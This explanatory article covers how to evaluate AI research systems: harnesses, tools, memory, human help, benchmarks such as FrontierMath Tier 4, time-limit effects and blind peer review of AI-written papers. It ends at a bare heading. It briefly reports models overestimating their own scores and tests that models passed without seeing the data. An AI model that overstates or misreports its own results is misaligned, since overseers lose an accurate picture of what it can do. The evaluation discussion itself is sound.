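# How to evaluate whole AI research systems, including their tools, memory and human intervention

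## What is an AI research system, and what does it mean to evaluate one?

An AI research system is a trained AI model and everything that equips it to work on a research problem: the software that runs it, the tools it can use, its stored notes, a budget of time and money, the people who take part, and a procedure for checking the results. Universities and companies use such systems to prove theorems, run machine-learning experiments and draft papers. Evaluating one means finding out what kind of research it can do, and how reliably, under stated conditions.

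The *base model* is the model alone. In current systems it is usually a large language model, a program that produces an answer by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. By itself it only continues text, so it cannot open a file, run a program or recall yesterday's work. The *harness* (some papers say "scaffold") is the software that calls the model, splits up the work, runs the tools and determines what the model sees at each step. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, gives the usual formula, "agent = model + harness". Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) similarly separates the core engine from the complete product around it. "AI research system" is the wider term, because it also includes the people and the checking.

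### One run, step by step

Suppose a mathematician studies a family of polynomials, one for each graph (a network of points joined by lines). All the roots are real numbers in every example she has worked out, and she wants to know whether this is always true. She writes the question as "prove or disprove", attaches two papers, and allows the system twelve hours and $500 of computing. The question, its materials and its criterion of success make up the *task*, and the limits on time, money and computation are the *budget*. When she starts the system, she begins a *run*, which is one execution of a system on one task, from start to stop.

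The harness assembles a prompt from the question, standing instructions and a list of tools. A *tool* is anything the model can operate, such as a code interpreter, web search, a proof checker or, in other sciences, laboratory equipment. The model can operate a tool only by writing a request in an agreed format. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. Here the model requests a literature search, then writes a program that computes the polynomial for every connected graph with up to nine points. All of these polynomials have only real roots.

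As it works, the system saves notes on small cases, a failed induction and a promising lemma. *Memory* is whatever a system carries from one model call, run or task to the next. The harness has to supply it because the model retains nothing between calls. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness for long proofs that passes a rejected draft and the objections to it into the next round, and keeps reusable results in a shared directory.

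After five hours, the working history has almost filled the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. The harness replaces the history with a two-page summary so that the work can continue, a step called *compaction*. The summary omits the fact that the program covered only connected graphs.

The model drafts a proof, and the harness passes it to an *internal checker*, which the system uses to check its own work during a run. Here the checker is a fresh call to the same base model, which is told to look for errors and is not shown the reasoning behind the draft. Rethlas, one of the systems that Liu describes, has a checker of this kind and accepts a proof only when the checker's report lists no critical errors and no gaps. The imagined checker rejects the draft because one lemma assumes that a path connects any two points, which is false for a graph in several pieces.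 The rejected draft still counts as an *attempt*, which is one try at the task that the system could have put forward as its result. A run may contain several attempts.

That evening the mathematician reads the log and types one sentence saying that the polynomial of a graph in several pieces is the product of the polynomials of the pieces. The roots of a product are the roots of its factors, so it is enough to consider connected graphs. Her sentence is an example of *human intervention*, which is anything a person does between the choice of the task and the final verdict that could change the result. Restarting a crashed program, picking the best of four drafts, or repairing a paragraph before the expert sees it would also count.

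The second draft passes the checker and the run ends. The *stopping rule* is the condition under which a run ends, whether or not anyone set it beforehand. This run would end when the checker accepted a draft or twelve hours had passed. If time had run out first, the system could have returned no proof and said so. Choosing to submit no answer is called *abstention*. Aletheia, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind, has the same parts. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*, it proposes, checks and revises solutions until its checker accepts one or it reaches a limit on attempts, and it can also report that it has no solution.

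An outside expert then spends two days on the proof. *Validation* is the procedure for establishing that a claimed result is right and answers the question asked. A flawless proof for connected graphs would have been right but would not have answered the question. The internal checker's acceptance does not show that the proof is right either, because, as Lin and colleagues point out, failure to find a defect does not establish correctness. Luo (2026), in *XScientist*, likewise treats a review by the system's own model, a report from an outside AI and certification by a qualified person as different forms of evidence.

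Sometimes the best judges are people who have already answered the question but not yet published. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used this idea to build a method called *shadow evaluation*. A system works on the question of an unpublished paper, without access to the paper or its findings, and the researchers who wrote the paper grade the output.

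### What a reported result depends on

The mathematician could now announce that a certain model had settled her question. She would be leaving out most of what happened. A fuller account takes this form:

result = f(task, base model, harness, tools, memory, budget, human intervention, validation)

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter expression, B(M, H), for the benchmark score of model M under harness H, and argues that the model and harness jointly produce every score. Its H includes the handling of tools, memory and output checks. *SpatialBench* (2025), a test on biological data, also counts the prompt, the tools and the retry policy as part of the harness. The longer expression separates these parts because an evaluator can change them separately. Removing or replacing one part to see how the result changes is called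 an *ablation*.

| Argument | What it covers | How a different choice could have changed the imagined run |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The question, its wording, the materials, the criterion of success | "Prove" instead of "prove or disprove" would have revealed that the statement is true |
| Base model | The exact version and its settings, such as reasoning effort | Another model might have dealt with disconnected graphs unprompted |
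| Harness | Prompts, division of work, internal checker, retries, stopping rule | Without the checker, the faulty first draft would have gone to the expert |
| Tools | Everything the model can operate, and with what access | Without code, the model would have had no table of small cases |
| Memory | Notes, earlier drafts, compaction, remains of earlier tasks | A fuller summary would have kept the word "connected" |
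| Budget | Time, money, computation | A six-hour limit would have ended the run before the hint |
| Human intervention | Hints, repairs, selection, restarts | Without the hint, the checker might never have accepted a draft |
| Validation | Who checks, for how long, by what standard | A hurried reader might have passed the first draft |

The function f can return different results for the same system and task, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. It is safer to think of f as giving a distribution of results, from which each run is one draw. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends several "trials" (attempts) per task for this reason. The guide also uses "evaluation harness" for the infrastructure that administers and grades a test, which is separate from the harness inside the system.

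The arguments also interact. A hint helps only a model that can use it. Zhang and colleagues expect a harness that stresses self-checking to help more when the model is often confidently wrong than when it is cautious. So in general, no fixed share of the result belongs to the model, and its contribution is defined only relative to a particular set of alternatives.

A score reported with a model's name specifies one of the eight arguments, or two if the benchmark's name specifies the task. Sometimes even the model's name is ambiguous, because a system can call several models. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), a test on unpublished research mathematics, lists the base models each entrant calls, and one entrant calls five.

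### Four claims that people rest on one score

Zhang and colleagues observe that readers treat the same number as a property of the model, a measure of the field's progress or a property of the agent, and that only the last reading is well defined under current reporting. For research systems, it helps to separate four claims.

"This model is capable" is a claim about one part of the system, so evidence for it has to hold the other parts fixed. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, runs every model under identical harness code, with no prompt or retry rule written for a particular model. It avoids commercial harnesses because their engineering would affect the scores and because they change between releases. However, a single harness may suit some models better than others, so the ranking may not hold in other harnesses. Repeating the comparison in several harnesses gives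 stronger evidence. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests the organisation of scattered records, pairs nine models with five harnesses and treats the 45 combinations as separate systems.

To show that a system is capable, an evaluator can test the model and harness together, as their makers intended, but has to specify the whole configuration and run it often enough to estimate a success rate. *SciExam for ENSO* (2026), in which AI systems build climate models, compares complete systems but ran each one only once. It therefore presents its comparisons as judgments of the resulting climate models, not of the performance to expect from each system. A single success shows that a system can produce a result, but not how often it would do so again.

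Supporting the claim that a system works without people requires a record of everything people did, including the work before the first prompt, which can be considerable. In the ordinary modes of the research agent in *Infinity Machine* (2026), a person writes the problem statement, the program that verifies solutions, a starting solution and the notes. Its autonomous mode begins from a plain-text goal, and agents write the rest. Calling a system autonomous doesn't establish that it works without people. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to any system that selects its own next action within at least one stage of research, so an autonomous system may still depend on people at every other stage. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) grades autonomy on five levels by who controls the workflow, who executes it and who has authority over validation. At L2,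 AI does substantive research work and people decide whether to accept it. The imagined run would probably belong at this level, because the system did nearly all the labour but people supplied the hint and the verdict.

A system's score when working alone cannot establish that it helps researchers. The direct evidence would be a comparison of researchers with and without the system, on similar questions and preferably with random assignment, that counts the hours they spend checking its output as well as the hours it saves. A system that never finishes a proof could still save a mathematician a month by finding the right lemma in the literature, while another could produce correct proofs that nobody has time to untangle. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a system whose stated purpose is to support mathematicians, so counting the theorems it proves alone would miss much of what it is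 for. The First Proof mathematicians separated usefulness from solo performance from the start. *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes them calling commercial systems already "useful tools for mathematicians" while leaving open how well the systems solve research questions "on their own, without an expert in the loop".

### The research cycle and the part that tests cover

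All four claims also depend on what "research" includes. Research can usefully be divided into six stages: choosing a question, forming hypotheses, designing tests, running them, revising in light of the results, and writing up. The order is loose, and researchers often return to the hypothesis or even the question after a failed test. Liu instead divides mathematical research into discovery, problem solving, verification, understanding, communication and application, and says that the systems in his notes target only problem solving and verification.

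In the imagined run, the mathematician chose the question and supplied the hypothesis that all roots are real. The system designed a test (computing every small connected graph), ran it, revised a proof and wrote it up. Common kinds of evaluation divide the cycle roughly as follows.

| Stage | Competition-style problem | Machine-learning task with a fixed metric | Research problem with an expert-graded proof | Shadow evaluation |
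|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | no | no | no | no |
| Forming hypotheses | little | partly | partly | yes |
| Designing tests | no | little | little | yes |
| Executing | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Revising | little | yes, towards the metric | yes, within the run | yes |
| Writing up | sometimes | no | yes | yes |

Execution appears in every column because it is the easiest stage to score. In a machine-learning task with a fixed metric, the evaluator has already decided what counts as improvement, and the system searches for changes that improve the metric. Kirgis and colleagues argue that such a search cannot substitute for selecting candidate hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question, or recognising that an approach has failed and starting again. An expert-graded proof demands more because the system has to find its own intermediate lemmas, but the system is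 given the statement to prove, and the evaluators often know that a proof exists.

The first row is empty because evaluators who want to compare systems give them all the same question, which removes the system's choice. If a system picks its own question, someone also has to judge whether the question was worth asking. The autonomous mode of *Infinity Machine* does select its own problems. Its default goal avoids that judgement by restricting the choice to unsolved problems with a standing record, such as a number or a concrete construction, that software can verify exactly. Many research questions have no answer of that form.

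## Why do competition-style problems miss sustained research ability?

A competition-style problem always has an answer that software or a marker can check against a key. To turn the mathematician's question about graphs into such a problem, an evaluator would have to replace "do these polynomials always have only real roots?" with something like "what is the largest root of the polynomial of this graph?" The new question might be very hard, but answering it would require little of what she and the system did during the run.

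Five properties define a competition-style problem: someone else chose and worded it, the setter knows that it has an answer, the solution is short, grading is quick, and nothing learned on it matters for the next problem. Even very hard problems can have all five. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) run by the research organisation Epoch AI. Professional mathematicians wrote its problems at research level, yet they have all five properties. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the procedure. The model may reason and run Python code, and then submits a small program that returns its answer, often a whole number. The program has 30 seconds to run. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing answer earns none.

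### What each property leaves untested

Competition-style problems give a system a finished question, so they don't test whether it can find one worth asking. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the mathematicians behind First Proof, said in an interview carried by The Indian Express that identifying the big motivating question is often the key step in modern research. His colleague Lauren Williams divides mathematical research into finding the big question, developing a framework that breaks it into smaller ones, and solving those. She explained that First Proof tested only the solving because it is the easiest part to measure. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from battery research. Existing software can generate candidate materials for whatever property a researcher specifies, but someone first has to judge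 whether conductivity, stability or ease of manufacture is holding the field back.

Wording the question takes skill too. When Tamara Kolda, another First Proof author, tried her problem on AI systems, they ignored key information in it, so she revised the statement and added more explicit instructions. This was a reasonable way to make the test fairer, but the test then no longer measured whether the systems could handle the looser wording.

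The system can also safely assume that an answer exists. Researchers often can't, so they have to decide when to drop an approach, when to suspect that the statement is false and when to give up. Tier 4's scoring gives no credit for this kind of judgement, since a wrong guess scores no lower than abstaining. Some evidence suggests that systems are weak at it. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains, in which agents ignored evidence in 68% of the records and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%. In one of the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, an agent refuted all six of its own approaches within fourteen hours and never revised its approach again, although 110 hours remained.

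Problems with short solutions don't test whether a system can sustain work for a long time. First Proof avoided questions whose answers need more than five pages. Tier 4 ends a conversation after one million tokens (words or pieces of words), counting both what the model reads and writes. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) set 26 long engineering tasks on which Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 used an average of 211 million tokens, also counting input and output.

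Length matters because mistakes accumulate. Suppose that a piece of work has n steps, that a system gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and that a single mistake ruins the result. The probability of success is then pⁿ. For two imaginary systems, this gives:

| Probability of getting one step right | Success over 10 steps | Success over 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 82% | 2% |
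| 0.995 | 95% | 37% |

The two systems look similar on the short problem, but on the long one the second succeeds about twenty times as often. The formula underestimates success in real research, because researchers find and repair mistakes. But finding mistakes is part of sustained research ability, and a ten-step problem gives little opportunity to show it. According to a survey by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, the older model Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.0% of the subproblems in SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but only 4.6% of the complete problems, even though experts had already divided them into parts.

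When grading is quick, a system does not need to judge its own work, because the grader does. It also does not need a convincing argument. On Tier 4, a correct number earns full credit even if the argument behind it is faulty. Cole and colleagues tested self-assessment directly by asking fourteen models to forecast their scores for engineering work on hidden test cases. All fourteen forecast too high, by 21 points out of 100 on average. People have the same difficulty judging work when grading is slow. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company first thought its attempt at the second problem was likely correct, and changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

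Finally, each competition problem stands alone, so an evaluator can shuffle the problems without changing the test. In research, knowing that a lemma failed can save a week of work months later. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tests whether an agent learns from earlier work by giving it a sequence of five tasks and comparing it with a copy that starts each task afresh. As the time allowed per task rose from 15 minutes to an hour, the experienced agent's advantage in its first solution grew, but its advantage in the final result shrank, probably because the fresh copy used the extra time to catch up. Ordinary benchmarks reset the system before every problem, so they cannot measure either effect.

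OpenAI gave a similar list of omissions in February 2026. It wrote that benchmarks "can miss some of the hardest parts of research", and listed keeping a long argument on course, finding suitable abstractions, coping with ambiguous wording, and writing proofs that hold up when experts examine them. OpenAI was not a neutral judge, because it was presenting its own attempts at First Proof, a test of the kind it was recommending, and believed at least five of them had a high chance of being correct. But whatever its motives were, the omissions are visible in the design of the benchmarks.

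### How far systems have used up Tier 4

A test is *saturated* when the best systems solve nearly all of it, so it can no longer distinguish between them. Tier 4 became saturated about fourteen months after its launch. QbitAI's (量子位) *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) gives the first and last scores in the table below. Epoch published the other scores on the original problems in *FrontierMath Tier 4: Battle Royale*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The remaining two come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

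| Problem set | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Best system at launch, July 2025 | about 5% |
| Original | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| Original | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% |
| Original | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| Corrected, June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | about 75% |
| Corrected, June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% |
| Corrected, June 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% |

The scores in the table are not all directly comparable. In June 2026 Epoch corrected twelve of the original 50 problems and removed seven, so some of the jump from 38% to 75% may come from better problems and answer keys. These changes do not explain the rise within each half of the table. Testing conditions also varied; for example, Epoch ran GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on a website, while The Decoder's figures come from Epoch's standard harness.

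Epoch keeps 41 of the 43 corrected problems private, and 97.6% would correspond to 40 of those 41. QbitAI reports that Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. At that point every problem had been solved at least once by some AI, which is a weaker achievement than solving every problem on every attempt.

A nearly perfect score on an older benchmark can still leave much room for improvement, as a newer one from Epoch shows. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* counts 652 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, selected 68 of these for their interest and difficulty. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof, on a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two problems, or 3%.

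Factors other than the difficulty of research may explain part of the fall from 97.6% to 3%. The Erdős set includes only problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026, and some may be beyond any known method. Writing proofs in Lean also adds work, and a larger budget might raise the score. Still, the comparison shows that a system can solve nearly all of a very hard set of problems with known answers and almost none of a set without them.

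### What the scores are evidence for

*Construct validity* is the extent to which a test measures what it claims to measure. Evaluators first need to define the construct, the quality they want to measure, which here is the ability to carry out sustained research. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that without a clear characterisation of intelligence, evaluations of AI risk becoming fragmented across tasks and research programmes. "Research ability" is hardly a clearer term, so evaluations of it run a similar risk.

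A test can lack construct validity because it rewards something irrelevant. Bisht and colleagues cite question-answering tests about chest X-rays on which some models achieved top scores without receiving any X-rays. Leaked answers can also distort a test, but they are a poor explanation of GPT-5.2 Pro's and GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on FrontierMath's Tier 4. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 original problems that Epoch used for scoring, with their solutions, but both models did better on the 20 problems that Epoch had withheld. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 50% of the withheld problems and 18% of the others, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% and 25%.

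A test can also measure only part of the ability it is meant to measure, and this is the more serious problem for Tier 4. Astra's score is good evidence that it can find exact answers to very hard, well-posed questions within the test's limits. It is much weaker evidence that Astra could start from a vague question, work on it for a month and produce a result that specialists accept. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues distinguish five strengths of claim: plausible appearance, correctness on a task, competence visible in records of the process, performance calibrated against people or practical benefit, and scientific contribution. They leave scientific contribution as a direction for future evaluations. Most of the evaluations they classify support only a claim of correctness on a task, and by their definitions a Tier 4 score also supports that claim.

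Bisht and colleagues also criticize benchmarks on *ecological validity*, the extent to which a test's tasks resemble real work. In science, each question depends on earlier answers, but many benchmarks reward a single correct prediction. This mismatch matters less than it seems, because short problems would still be useful if scores on them reliably predicted success in long research. Evaluators could check this by lengthening the tasks and seeing whether the same systems stay ahead.

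### Longer tests can reverse a ranking

RE-Bench, published in 2024, compared AI agents with human experts on seven tasks in machine-learning research engineering. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues report that 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. The agents did better than the experts when given two hours per task, but worse when both had more time. Current agents are far ahead of those from 2024, so the result doesn't show who would lead today. But an evaluator who had used only the two-hour limit would have reached the opposite conclusion from one who had used only the longest.

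Even RE-Bench's longest time budget involved less sustained work than it seems. The 32-hour human score was the best of four separate eight-hour attempts, not the result of one 32-hour attempt. Agents could also split their time, and Cole and colleagues note that some did best with many 30-minute attempts and others with fewer two-hour attempts. RE-Bench therefore compared ways of dividing a total time budget.

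Later tests have found similar reversals between AI models. Cole and colleagues tested six models with between 1/128 of the time limit and the full limit, which is 4 to 18 hours depending on the task. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the full time, but the two were level at a quarter, and Fable led by 10 points at the full limit. The order changed within an hour in *ScienceIDE* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tests the repair and completion of scientific software. Astra had solved 49.6% of the tasks after ten minutes, against 25.9% for Claude Fable 5.1, but Fable moved ahead at about 31 minutes. The second result is less certain because Geng and colleagues reconstructed it from one-hour runs, and a model that knew it had only ten minutes might have worked differently. Neither study included human experts, so neither updates RE-Bench's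 comparison between people and machines.

A likely explanation is that short and long time limits reward different abilities. *TML-Bench* (2026), a data-science test with limits of 4, 10 and 20 minutes, describes "fast baseline" and "iterative improvement" as different capabilities. A system that quickly produces something adequate wins under a short limit but loses under a long one to a system that keeps improving its work. The time limit can also change which tasks look easy. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests whether agents can write new tasks modelled on those of three existing benchmarks. When one model had 180 minutes instead of 45, its average score rose from 0.184 to 0.541, and the benchmark on which it had scored second best became its best.

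Several short attempts may not match one long attempt. In a randomised comparison on five of their tasks, Cole and colleagues gave two models either one full-length run or two half-length runs, and submitted the half-length result that did better on the visible cases. The full-length run scored 5.7 points higher, and still scored 3.4 points higher when they chose the better half-length result in hindsight. These are engineering tasks where steady improvement raises a numerical score, so the margin might differ for a proof that depends on one idea.

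Giving agents more time does not by itself create a test of sustained research. *ResearchGym* (2026), in which agents try to improve on published machine-learning methods, found that gains usually levelled off after about nine hours, and that agents spent much of their remaining effort on retries, debugging and repeating similar experiments. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), which covers 135 submissions by nine agents on open scientific problems, the agents that ran longer on a given paper tended to pass fewer checks. That comparison is observational and largely reflects differences between agents, so it does not show that extra time made any agent worse, but it does mean that running time is a poor measure of progress.

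### The case for bounded tests

A bounded test, with fixed problems, a fixed limit and fixed scoring, has practical advantages over open-ended research. Once the problems exist, grading needs no experts. Evaluators can repeat the test often enough to estimate a success rate, and can give every system the same problems under the same conditions. Longer work soon becomes expensive to test. At the average of $105 per attempt that Cole and colleagues report for Claude Fable 5.2, eight attempts at each of their 26 tasks cost about $22,000 in model use alone. Their grading is automatic, but when experts have to read the output, their days of work add to the cost.

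Scores on bounded tests also tend to move together. GPT-5.4 Pro set records on both Tier 4 and the easier tiers of FrontierMath, and Claude Fable 5 later took the top scores on both. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* traces five years of progress, from a model that scored 55% on a school arithmetic test, just below a group of children, through the SAT and competitions to open problems. Such parallel improvement would be surprising if each test measured an unrelated trick. The models may have become better at reasoning in general, or they may have benefited from training on mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Gains from that training might not extend to research in which nobody can check an answer quickly.

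The strongest evidence for bounded tests is the research that high-scoring models have gone on to do. OpenAI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, with 35 of 42 points, and four months later published case studies in which GPT-5 helped researchers make progress in several sciences. In 2026 an internal version of Astra produced new results on ten well-known open problems, according to the OpenAI statement quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The results included a disproof of a longstanding conjecture about groups, a basic structure in algebra. OpenAI put the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at about $2,000 and released a Lean certificate for each argument. So at least some of the skill that models show on problems with known answers carries over to problems whose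 answers nobody knew.

How often it carries over is harder to say. Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but his statement doesn't include the number of attempts. Without that number, we can't calculate a success rate, and ten successes in twenty attempts would be a far better result than ten in a thousand. Adamczewski and Bloom fixed their 68 problems beforehand, so their 3% is informative even though it is so low.

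The successes also don't show which ability produced them. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* discusses an unnamed OpenAI model that disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Erdős in geometry. A mathematician then got the same result from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already public. The essay concludes that claims of progress need controls, because the first success might have come from searching across many problems or from better prompting. Mowshowitz notes that two other models reproduced one of Astra's ten results in ordinary chats, and suggests that the barrier is often just asking the right question. If so, part of the achievement belongs to whoever chose the problem, and competition-style tests leave that choice out.

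Bounded tests can keep their practical advantages, including fair comparison, without known answers or short solutions. FrontierMath Erdős gives every system the same problems and budget and uses software to check the results, although nobody knew the answers when the test began. However, Erdős and Bloom still chose and worded the problems for the systems, and each problem still stands alone.

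## Which tasks can show whether a system does sustained research?

Tasks that leave more of a research project to the system are better tests of sustained research, but they are harder to grade. Evaluators use four main designs, which make this trade-off differently.

| Design | What the system receives | Stages of research it reaches | Who grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long engineering task | A goal, a metric and a time limit | Running experiments, revising towards the metric, some choice of method | Software |
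| Replication | A published study, sometimes with its code and data | Running experiments, sometimes rebuilding the design | Software or a marking scheme |
| Blind peer review | A broad topic | Everything from choosing a question to writing up | Reviewers who don't know which papers came from AI |
| Shadow evaluation | The question of an unpublished paper | Everything from hypotheses to writing up | The authors of that paper |

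### Engineering tasks and replication

PostTrainBench gives an agent a fixed amount of time to train small language models further, and software scores the resulting models on question-answering tests. In MLS-Bench, an agent devises and implements an improvement to an existing machine-learning method. The agent may change only a narrow part of the code, and software compares the result with what human experts achieved. Kirgis and colleagues consider MLS-Bench the closest of the automatically scored tests to open-ended research, because the agent has to work out what might help. However, the evaluators choose both the method to be improved and the metric.

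A system given a long time limit may still need help to keep working. According to a note on the PostTrainBench leaderboard, someone prompted GPT-5.5's agent to continue each time it stopped before its time ran out. Its score therefore depends partly on a person deciding that there was more to do.

Automatic grading makes it easy to repeat a task, so evaluators can also measure how much extra attempts help. An older example is MLE-bench, a set of 75 past data-science competitions. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1-preview scored well enough for a medal in 16.9% of its attempts. When it had eight attempts at each competition, at least one reached that level 34.1% of the time.

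Software can also measure whether an idea works, which may be hard to judge by reading about it. In MLRC-Bench, where agents propose and implement methods for seven research competitions, ratings of a method's novelty had almost no correlation with its performance (−0.06). Novelty ratings are therefore a poor substitute for measuring performance, although the ratings could still be accurate, because a new idea can fail.

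Replication tests use published research as the task. In CORE-Bench, the agent receives the code and data of a published study and has to reproduce the results. In PaperBench (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), agents have to replicate AI research papers. In both cases, somebody else has already chosen the question and found an approach that works. The agent still has to deal with missing software, unclear instructions and failed experiments, which are all part of real research. Kirgis and colleagues note that current models reproduce published research far better than models did two years ago, and a 2026 paper on CORE-Bench by Nadgir and colleagues is titled *Life after benchmark saturation*.

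A program can run and still produce the wrong result. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues describe ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks from science. In one setup, a Claude model produced a program that ran for 92.2% of the tasks but a correct result for only 32.4%, even when the evaluators took the best of three attempts.

*EXP-Bench* (2025) shows in more detail where agents fail. It contains 461 tasks from 51 published AI papers and checks the design, implementation, execution and analysis of each experiment. Agents scored 20–35% on individual aspects such as design or implementation, but completed only 0.5% of the experiments successfully. The accumulation of mistakes described earlier could explain the gap. A 27% chance of success on each of the four aspects gives 0.27⁴, or about 0.5%, for the whole experiment, although scores on single aspects are not quite success rates. A test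 that scored each aspect separately would have missed how rarely agents complete a whole experiment. The agents date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

### Blind peer review: one paper out of three

Peer review lets evaluators grade research that has no metric and no known answer. The best-known example is an experiment with The AI Scientist-v2, a system that proposes ideas, searches the literature, writes and runs code, and drafts papers. As Yamada, Lange and colleagues report in *THE AI SCIENTIST-v2* (2025), they submitted three of its manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop was about negative results and unexpected findings. The manuscripts came about as follows:

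1. The system generated about twenty ideas from the workshop's theme. The team then changed the prompt to encourage practical applications and obtained about twenty more.
2. The team chose three ideas, two from the first batch and one from the second.
3. The system carried out each idea several times from different random starting points and wrote a manuscript each time.
4. The team read the manuscripts and submitted the best one for each idea.

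The reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 submissions might come from AI, but not which ones. One of the three AI-generated manuscripts received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, above the average acceptance threshold, and the other two scored below it. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* that the organisers would very likely have accepted the highest-scoring manuscript, but the team withdrew it, as arranged with the organisers beforehand.

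The paper tested a training method meant to help neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts, and found no significant benefit. When Yamada and colleagues examined the code, they discovered that about 57% of the test data might overlap with the training data. One figure also contradicted the text. They still considered the paper good enough for the workshop, but judged that none of the three papers would meet the standard of the main conference.

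The three manuscripts were selected in two rounds, first from about forty ideas and then from several manuscripts for each idea, so one success in three is not the system's success rate. Such selection can make a large difference. On MLE-bench, allowing the same model eight attempts doubled its success rate. Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that passed review, and they left the question of how often for later work.

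Lu and colleagues argue that the selection only saved money, because without it the system would have produced the same papers along with many others. This is a fair defence of the claim that the system can write such a paper. But a success rate would also have to include the other papers, and most of them never reached a reviewer.

Even without any selection, three submissions would be too few to estimate the success rate well. If they had been independent trials, one acceptance out of three would give a standard 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 91%. The workshop was also easier to get into than the main conference, accepting 70% of submissions compared with 32%. Three typical workshop submissions would have produced about two acceptances on average, so one is slightly below average, but chance could easily explain the difference.

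### How noisy is acceptance?

The same paper can also pass one review and fail the next. NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, measured this in 2014 and 2021 by sending some papers to two separate committees. According to a summary by Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process.

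These two figures may seem inconsistent, but they fit together because most papers fail. Suppose that each committee accepts 50 of 200 papers and that they disagree on 50:

| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 25 | 25 |
| First committee rejects | 25 | 125 |

The committees agree on 150 of the 200 papers, but mostly because they reject the same ones. Of the 50 papers that the first committee accepts, the second rejects half. If the committees had chosen at random, the second would have rejected about three-quarters of them. So acceptance by one committee is informative, but it is weak evidence about any single paper.

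An automated reviewer might seem to offer a way around this, because it can read any number of papers. Lu and colleagues built one and compared its decisions with those of ICLR. They measured its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its success on accepted papers and its success on rejected ones. It reached 66% on papers from 2025, the same as the NeurIPS committees had achieved in predicting each other. But the errors were of opposite kinds:

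| | Rejected an accepted paper | Accepted a rejected paper |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS committee, compared with another committee | 52% | 17% |
| Automated reviewer, compared with ICLR's decisions | 17% | 52% |

The papers came from different conferences, so the comparison is not exact. Still, an automated reviewer that accepts half the papers that people reject would make a research system look better than it is.

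The other way to reduce noise is to submit many papers, but this burdens reviewers. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original AI Scientist produced papers for about $15 each, and that another system, FARS, wrote 100 papers in 228 hours. At that price, a developer could submit dozens of papers and be tempted to announce only the ones that pass. Kirgis and colleagues give this as a reason to be wary of acceptances in general. Outsiders also often lack the records to check what happened. Ding and colleagues found that only 38% of the 24 research systems they examined came with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

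Acceptance at a more selective venue is better evidence, but it can still depend on human help. The company Intology reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted for the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. People took part in preparing the manuscript, reviewing it internally and replying to the reviewers. Kong and colleagues treat the reply to reviewers as part of a separate stage of research. Because people took part in that reply, Zochi's acceptance does not show that a system can handle that stage alone.

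### Shadow evaluations

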